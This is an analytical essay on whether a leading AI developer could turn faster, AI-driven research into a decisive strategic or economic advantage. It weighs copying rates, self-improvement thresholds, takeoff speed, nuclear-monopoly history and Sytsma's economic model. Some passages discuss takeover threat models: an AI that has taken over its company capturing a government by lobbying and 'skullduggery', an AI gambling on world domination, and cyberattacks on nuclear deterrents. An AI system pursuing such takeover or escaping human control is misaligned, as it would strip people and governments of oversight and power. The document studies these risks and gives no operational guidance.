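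A reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* objected that leaks might speed up far less than research, a point Kokotajlo had made in his original post. Kokotajlo replied that this would definitely be a factor, but he didn't know whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of leads.

The second row of the table shows that the lead in time would shrink, as Kokotajlo said, even as the leader could still get further ahead in ideas, as the reader said.

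Some channels for copying would become less effective as research speeds up. Suppose an engineer takes three months to leave the leader and start work at a rival. If the leader's capability grows at a continuous rate of 0.1 a month, then when she left it was 74% of what it is when she starts her new job. At 0.5 a month, it was only 22%. What she knows may still be useful, but the leader has advanced much further since she left than it would have at the slower rate.

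Other channels could speed up. MiniMax redirected its alleged distillation to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, and a follower's own AI agents could help it turn a stolen description into working code. Stealing a complete model could close most of the gap at once, although it would start to widen again immediately. In each case the follower still needs chips, which better AI doesn't provide.

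The leader may also cut off one way of copying by keeping its best models to itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns in a study of automated AI research that faster automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Distillers would then be copying from an older model just as research sped up.

Copying may also take some minimum time. The model assumes that a follower copies twice as fast when it has twice as much to copy, but the follower might not have enough engineers or chips to do that. If each technique took 5.6 months to copy however fast research moved, the lead in time would stay at 5.6 months. The leader's multiple at g = 0.5 would then be about 16, as if secrecy had stopped three quarters of the copying.

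Copying seems most likely to speed up somewhat, but less than research. Better AI can speed up distillation and hacking, while hiring, conversation and large training runs are harder to hurry. In that case the lead would shrink measured in time but grow measured in capability. This is a judgement about the channels, since nobody has measured δ even at today's pace.

Better security would prolong a halted leader's lead only modestly. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to only 14.9, because the follower does the last part of the work itself. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which export controls on chips might do, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

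### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The growth rate is as uncertain as the copying rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gather the main evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own work:

- Staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks, said that Claude made them about four times as productive.
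- The code that Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day, counted in lines, rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.

IFP describes another Anthropic experiment, in which AI models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

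These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but they are weak evidence of how much research has sped up. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers and got lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times. Its 2025 study of experienced software developers found that AI tools made them less productive. The safety experiment compared the models with only two people.

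Faster research should eventually lead to faster gains at the frontier, but the evidence for such gains conflicts. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the jump in the top ECI score that Globaïa lists for November holds up, it would be a sign of a speed-up.

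*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. In the model, when this number is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Developers can cross that line before any acceleration becomes visible, so a steady trend wouldn't prove that nothing has changed. Progress can also be fast without crossing it, for instance because companies are buying many more chips.

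Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI development is to a similar threshold, beyond which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. This would require better AI to add to research effort, the extra effort to produce better algorithms, and those algorithms to produce better AI.

They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. They infer from the relation between compute and ECI scores that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. An extra ECI point therefore leads to another point only if it raises research effort by about 15%.

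For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, their productivity has risen about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. On those figures, each extra point leads to only about 0.6 of another. AI would amplify progress from other sources, eventually making it more than twice as large, but AI alone couldn't keep it accelerating.

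The 9% is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely an overestimate, and because research effort also includes chips for experiments, which more productive staff don't supply. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate over those 8 would have been 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

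The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one estimate of catch-up progress suggests, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. But better algorithms alone would then add about 15 ECI points a year, slightly more than the frontier's entire recent rise of 14 points a year, even though training compute also grew a lot. The threefold figure therefore seems more consistent with the rest of the calculation.

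In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Effective compute is now growing at roughly 0.22 a month, if algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold. With δ at 0.133, tripling that rate would shorten the lead from 4.5 months to 2.7 but raise the leader's multiple from 2.6 to 5.9. Both groups made their forecasts before Anthropic reported any of the 2026 figures above.

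An acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". For example, if software uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double that use. Once it had done so, further progress would depend on parts of the work that AI hadn't sped up.

Followers have time to catch up when a growth spurt ends, much as they do during a halt. If growth fell back from 0.5 to 0.1 a month and copying continued at the same rate, the leader's multiple would drop from 4.8 to about 2.1 within six months.

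## How large a lead must be to become decisive

A model of faster research can predict how far ahead a leader gets, but not how large a lead it needs to overpower everyone else. A leader whose AI is five times as capable as its nearest rival's might only win most of the market, or it might be able to disarm every other country.

### Whether one project finishes alone

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) takes with the usual lag between the leading project and the next. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before the second project starts. If it takes ten years, the two projects' transitions overlap for most of that time, and other projects probably join them.

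Lags in past technology races have ranged from months to years. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. A transition lasting days or weeks would therefore probably leave a single winner, and one lasting decades would leave several powerful projects. A transition lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome.

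Bostrom also expected progress to speed up once AI did most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, quotes him as saying that this makes a decisive advantage for the leader more likely "even if the takeoff [the transition] is not fast". *Superintelligence 6*, a post from the book's online reading group, lays out his case for a fast or medium takeoff, but its writer doesn't think the case holds.

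The scenario in Gan's paper shows why acceleration matters. Its capability scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering (0%) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (100%). At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to cover this range. The first half takes about 15 months and the second takes three, because AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast with the same compute.

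The figures below are for a follower that is identical to the leader but starts six months later and copies nothing. Gan models a different follower, so these figures are calculated from his equations.

| Months since the leader's transition began | Leader | Identical follower | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −5.8% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 29.4% | 9.9% | 19.5 |
| 15 | 49.3% | 17.8% | 31.5 |
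| 18 | 100% | 29.4% | 70.6 |

When the leader finishes, the follower is less than a third of the way up the scale. The lag has stayed at six months, but the capability gap has grown twelvefold. This happens even though the transition is three times as long as the lag, so both projects are in transition together for a year. A follower one month behind would have reached only 75%.

Copying at the rate in Gan's calibration makes little difference to this. By the same equations, the follower in that calibration, which relies mostly on copying, would be a little over a third of the way up the scale when the leader reached the top.

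The result depends on the assumed acceleration. If the leader moved at a steady pace for 18 months, an identical follower six months behind would be two thirds of the way through when the leader finished. The 18-month figure is also the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement. The follower still finishes six months later, so the leader has a decisive advantage only if it can do something in those six months that its rival can't undo.

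### What thirty years was worth in the industrial era

Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how long a lead must be to become decisive. He applied the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful state would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939 against every country in 1910 combined.

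Much of his evidence comes from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer ones.

In Kokotajlo's account, the AI transition runs 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial one, so if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in AI. He thought companies could build up such a lead because they can prevent technology leaks more easily than countries can. Britain, for example, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and skills over several decades.

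His arithmetic seems too generous when he equates a lead that has narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year mark only if technology moves at least 60 times as fast. The present American lead over China, roughly four to eight months, would need a speed-up of 45 to 90 times to reach that mark.

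Kokotajlo's later correction applies here too. If the lead in months shrinks as fast as research speeds up, the leader is no closer to dominance than before. In comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said it would help to have data on whether the lead needed for dominance, measured in years, has shrunk as the number of new ideas per year has risen.

One reader disputed the comparison with 1910, arguing that Germany's army in 1939 needed fuel, steel and munitions that the industry of 1910 couldn't supply in the right quantity or quality. Its tanks might therefore have run out of fuel before they had conquered Europe. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe first and used the industry there, or reorganised its own economy within a year or two. The reader also pointed out that American forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with roughly a 30-year lead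 in weapons, and the war still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

Another reader noticed that the historical cases involve whole countries. A country 30 years ahead has better mines, factories, railways and engineers, while an AI company with a secret lead would be one advanced firm in an otherwise ordinary economy. The right comparison might be a single company sent back 30 years, and it's much less obvious that such a company could conquer anything.

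The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are hard to credit to technology alone. Participants in the discussion that Katja Grace opened debated them as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men twice brought down empires of millions. But the Spaniards also had help from epidemics, captured rulers and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies too. That is fair, but it means the size of the technical lead is a poor guide to who would win.

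### States and companies

Paul Christiano accepted more of Kokotajlo's argument than Kokotajlo had expected. He had doubts about companies, but wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as progress speeds up.

Christiano argued that once AI was valuable enough to decide such contests, computers would account for a large share of all spending, so a project with more compute than everyone else would have to be a coalition of states. A company that hoarded its technology would also lose income, leaving it with less compute than rivals that sold theirs. If a company did become economically dominant, he thought governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs.

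He made a similar point with numbers in the 2014 discussion. A team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries.

AI companies are much bigger now. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute in early 2026. Ten thousand times that is $180 trillion, well above the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. But a 10,000-fold gain in productivity is still an enormous assumption, and producing that much would require factories, energy and customers as well as software.

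Kokotajlo replied that small groups often take control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government using better technology for lobbying and activism, plus "some skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken over the company. He thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

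He also replied that a government can fund a secret project by taxing the whole AI economy, so the project never has to sell anything.

This reply weakens Christiano's distinction between states and companies, but it doesn't show that a company could go on to dominate the world. A company that captured the American government would control a state some months ahead of China, which it would still have to overcome. Copying does less to prevent the takeover at home, because foreign rivals that catch up can't protect a government from a company inside its borders.

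### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to Dialogue Review, Americans seriously discussed building up the arsenal, threatening the Soviet Union and, if necessary, striking first. The mathematician John von Neumann urged the country to pursue a decisive advantage, according to a comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*.

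It never did, partly because it had few bombs. These are common estimates of the two arsenals.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 |

Aircraft had to carry the bombs past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns, since neither side had long-range missiles. Each early bomb exploded with the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, enough to wreck a city but not an industrial country. One participant in Grace's discussion noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it.

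The Soviet army could also retaliate without atomic bombs. American intelligence estimated that it could mobilise 245 divisions and send 120 of them into western Europe. American planners thought they couldn't defend the region. Several of their war plans had Western forces retreat to the Pyrenees, the mountains between France and Spain, while bombers attacked from Britain and Okinawa.

Nobody knew how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of when other countries would build one as a crucial influence on American policy. Some officials, including Secretary of War Henry Stimson, thought no country could keep the science secret forever, which made an agreement on international control more attractive. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for such control between July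 1944 and June 1946. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the American plan at the United Nations.

Another participant in Grace's discussion argued that the monopoly could have been decisive because the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the enemy was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. No one can test this, but the small size of the arsenal in the first years makes it less likely. The American advantage in numbers was far greater in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had a few bombs of its own. If the United States ever had enough bombs to win outright, it was probably near or after the end of its monopoly.

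The length of the United States' nuclear lead was therefore a poor measure of its military power. The lead lasted four years, but the country had almost no bombs to use in 1945. The same four years might have been very valuable if it had started with 300.

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Two differences make a lead in AI more dangerous than a lead in nuclear weapons. First, AI can speed up both AI research and weapons research, while a bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one. Second, a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns, but each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium.

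Unlike the United States in 1945, an AI leader would face rivals with nuclear weapons. To dominate them, it would have to stop nearly all of those weapons from reaching their targets. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that superintelligence might do this, for example through cyberattacks. Until the leader has that ability and trusts it to work, even a large research lead may not be enough to coerce a nuclear power.

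### Production, doubt and coalitions

A leader that discovers how to build decisive weapons still has to build enough of them. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs nine months to build enough to disarm its rival. The rival makes the same discovery in month six and needs only two months to build the few weapons that would deter an attack. It has them in month eight, a month before the leader is ready.

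If B is the leader's production time, L is its lead and D is the time the follower needs to build a deterrent after making the discovery, the leader gets its chance only if:

B < L + D

The leader's chances therefore improve if it can make its weapon quickly or if a deterrent takes a long time to make. A follower that already has a working deterrent is safe unless the leader can defeat that deterrent.

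Factories take a long time to build compared with an 18-month transition. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), estimates that a semiconductor plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. AI might shorten these times, but probably by less than it shortens research. If research went 60 times as fast as in the industrial era and factories only three times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 30 years of research at industrial-era rates but only 18 months of production.

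Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay because software needs no factory. A comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that software turns ideas into capabilities unusually cheaply, but that an AI lead must eventually produce something outside software to be a strategic threat. The attacker also has to survive its own attack, and *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* points out that an AI gains little by destroying civilisation if it relies on human-run power stations and can't build its own.

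A leader with enough weapons to win may still doubt that they would work. If it considers a failed attack nine times as bad as a successful one is good, it should attack only if it is more than 90% sure of success, and it can't easily test a surprise attack in advance. In Grace's discussion, one participant suggested that the United States would have refused a 50% chance of world domination if the other 50% was destruction, but that an AI with different values might take the gamble.

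AI Frontiers argues that if superintelligence promises a decisive military advantage, China would rationally see an American project to build it as an existential threat. China might then act before the project is finished, so the leader needs to be safe from attack during development.

Rivals can also join forces. Kokotajlo thought pooling AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. A large coalition would also struggle to keep secrets from the leader, which could keep using whatever leaked. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength, and noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries rarely unite against the first. Christiano thought a few individuals mattered less than Kokotajlo did. He expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, with many participants trading technology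 and computing power.

Gan's equations suggest that a coalition would have to form early. It could make up for weaker AI with more compute, but under his square-root rule the amount needed rises quickly. A coalition 5.8 points behind, as the identical follower is at the start, could match the leader's pace with 1.3 times the leader's compute. With the gap of month 12, it would need about 2.5 times the leader's compute, and by month 18 about 26 times, because the leader's AI would be five times as productive at research. This calculation ignores copying, which would help the coalition.

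Besides matching the leader's research, a coalition could refuse to sell the leader chips or the machines that make them, which few countries can produce. An embargo would hurt the leader most if it still depended on imports, and least if it had already stockpiled enough chips to finish its work.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

A leader might also become dominant through ordinary investment over many years, without a weapon or a sudden breakthrough. Sytsma calls this a *decisive economic advantage*, meaning that economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

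Sytsma's model follows two blocs of countries and tracks three gaps between them:

- technology, or how capable each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how much of its economy's work AI does
- hardware, or the chips, data centres and energy available to run the AI.

Better technology makes it worthwhile to deploy more AI, and deployment provides experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. Imitation counteracts this by shrinking the leader's technological advantage.

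When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations determine whether the lead grows. T is the technology gap and D now stands for the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale:

yearly change in T = pT + βD

yearly change in D = ρT + qD

Here β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology raises deployment. The rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would grow or shrink on their own are p and q. The rate p is negative if imitation outweighs any advantage that better AI gives the leader's own research, and positive if that advantage is larger. At p = −0.14, the technology gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it.

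The gaps shrink only if p + q is below zero and pq is greater than βρ. If p and q are both −0.2, pq is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps shrink. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. On a natural logarithmic scale, a gap that doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 takes the leader from about twice the follower's level to about four times.

In the growing case, the follower could catch up through faster imitation only if p fell below −0.45. Sytsma tries no value below −0.30, which he bases on how fast the value of past research fades in ordinary industries. In Gan's calibration, copying is several times faster, closing 10.6% of the gap a month, which is equivalent to a p of about −1.3 a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Gan models frontier AI and Sytsma models the technology of whole economies. But if imitation across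 an economy were anywhere near as fast as in Gan's calibration, the follower in this example would catch up.

Scarce hardware opens another route to dominance. The leader uses its extra income to buy chips, the chips let it deploy more AI, and deployment improves the AI. With h for the hardware gap's own tendency and μ for how strongly extra income raises hardware investment, the lead grows if:

βμ > p(h + μ)

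If p and h are again −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the lead grows whenever β exceeds 0.2. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, far above his maximum of 1. So when imitation is working, this route requires something like wartime investment.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded.

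These shares depend heavily on the values he chose to sample. He drew p evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 2,500 runs. In the model, the lead always grows when p is positive. The leader reached a hundredfold advantage in 2,024 runs, and p was positive in 1,942 of them. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative p, only 82, or about 5%, reached that advantage.

The upper limit for p depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma assumed that AI would make software progress four times as fast and that the leader would keep a quarter of the resulting gain after imitation. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same formula would put the limit near 0.2 instead of 0.5. The model is therefore better evidence that imitation decides the outcome than that the leader has an even chance of dominance.

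He also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. His strongest set of measures, which restricted the leader's chips and slowed its technology, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where p was negative but only 12% of those where p was positive. Starting measures earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

In a shorter post about the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cautions that the model tracks income and leaves out military power, alliances and third countries. The full report also assumes that AI can completely replace human labour. It notes that some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large gap if followers caught up disproportionately fast when they were further behind.

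Even an enormous income gap may not give the richer side control over the poorer one. The United States had roughly half of the world's industrial output after the Second World War and still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union. North Korea's economy today is about a thousandth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons give the United States a strong reason not to attack it.
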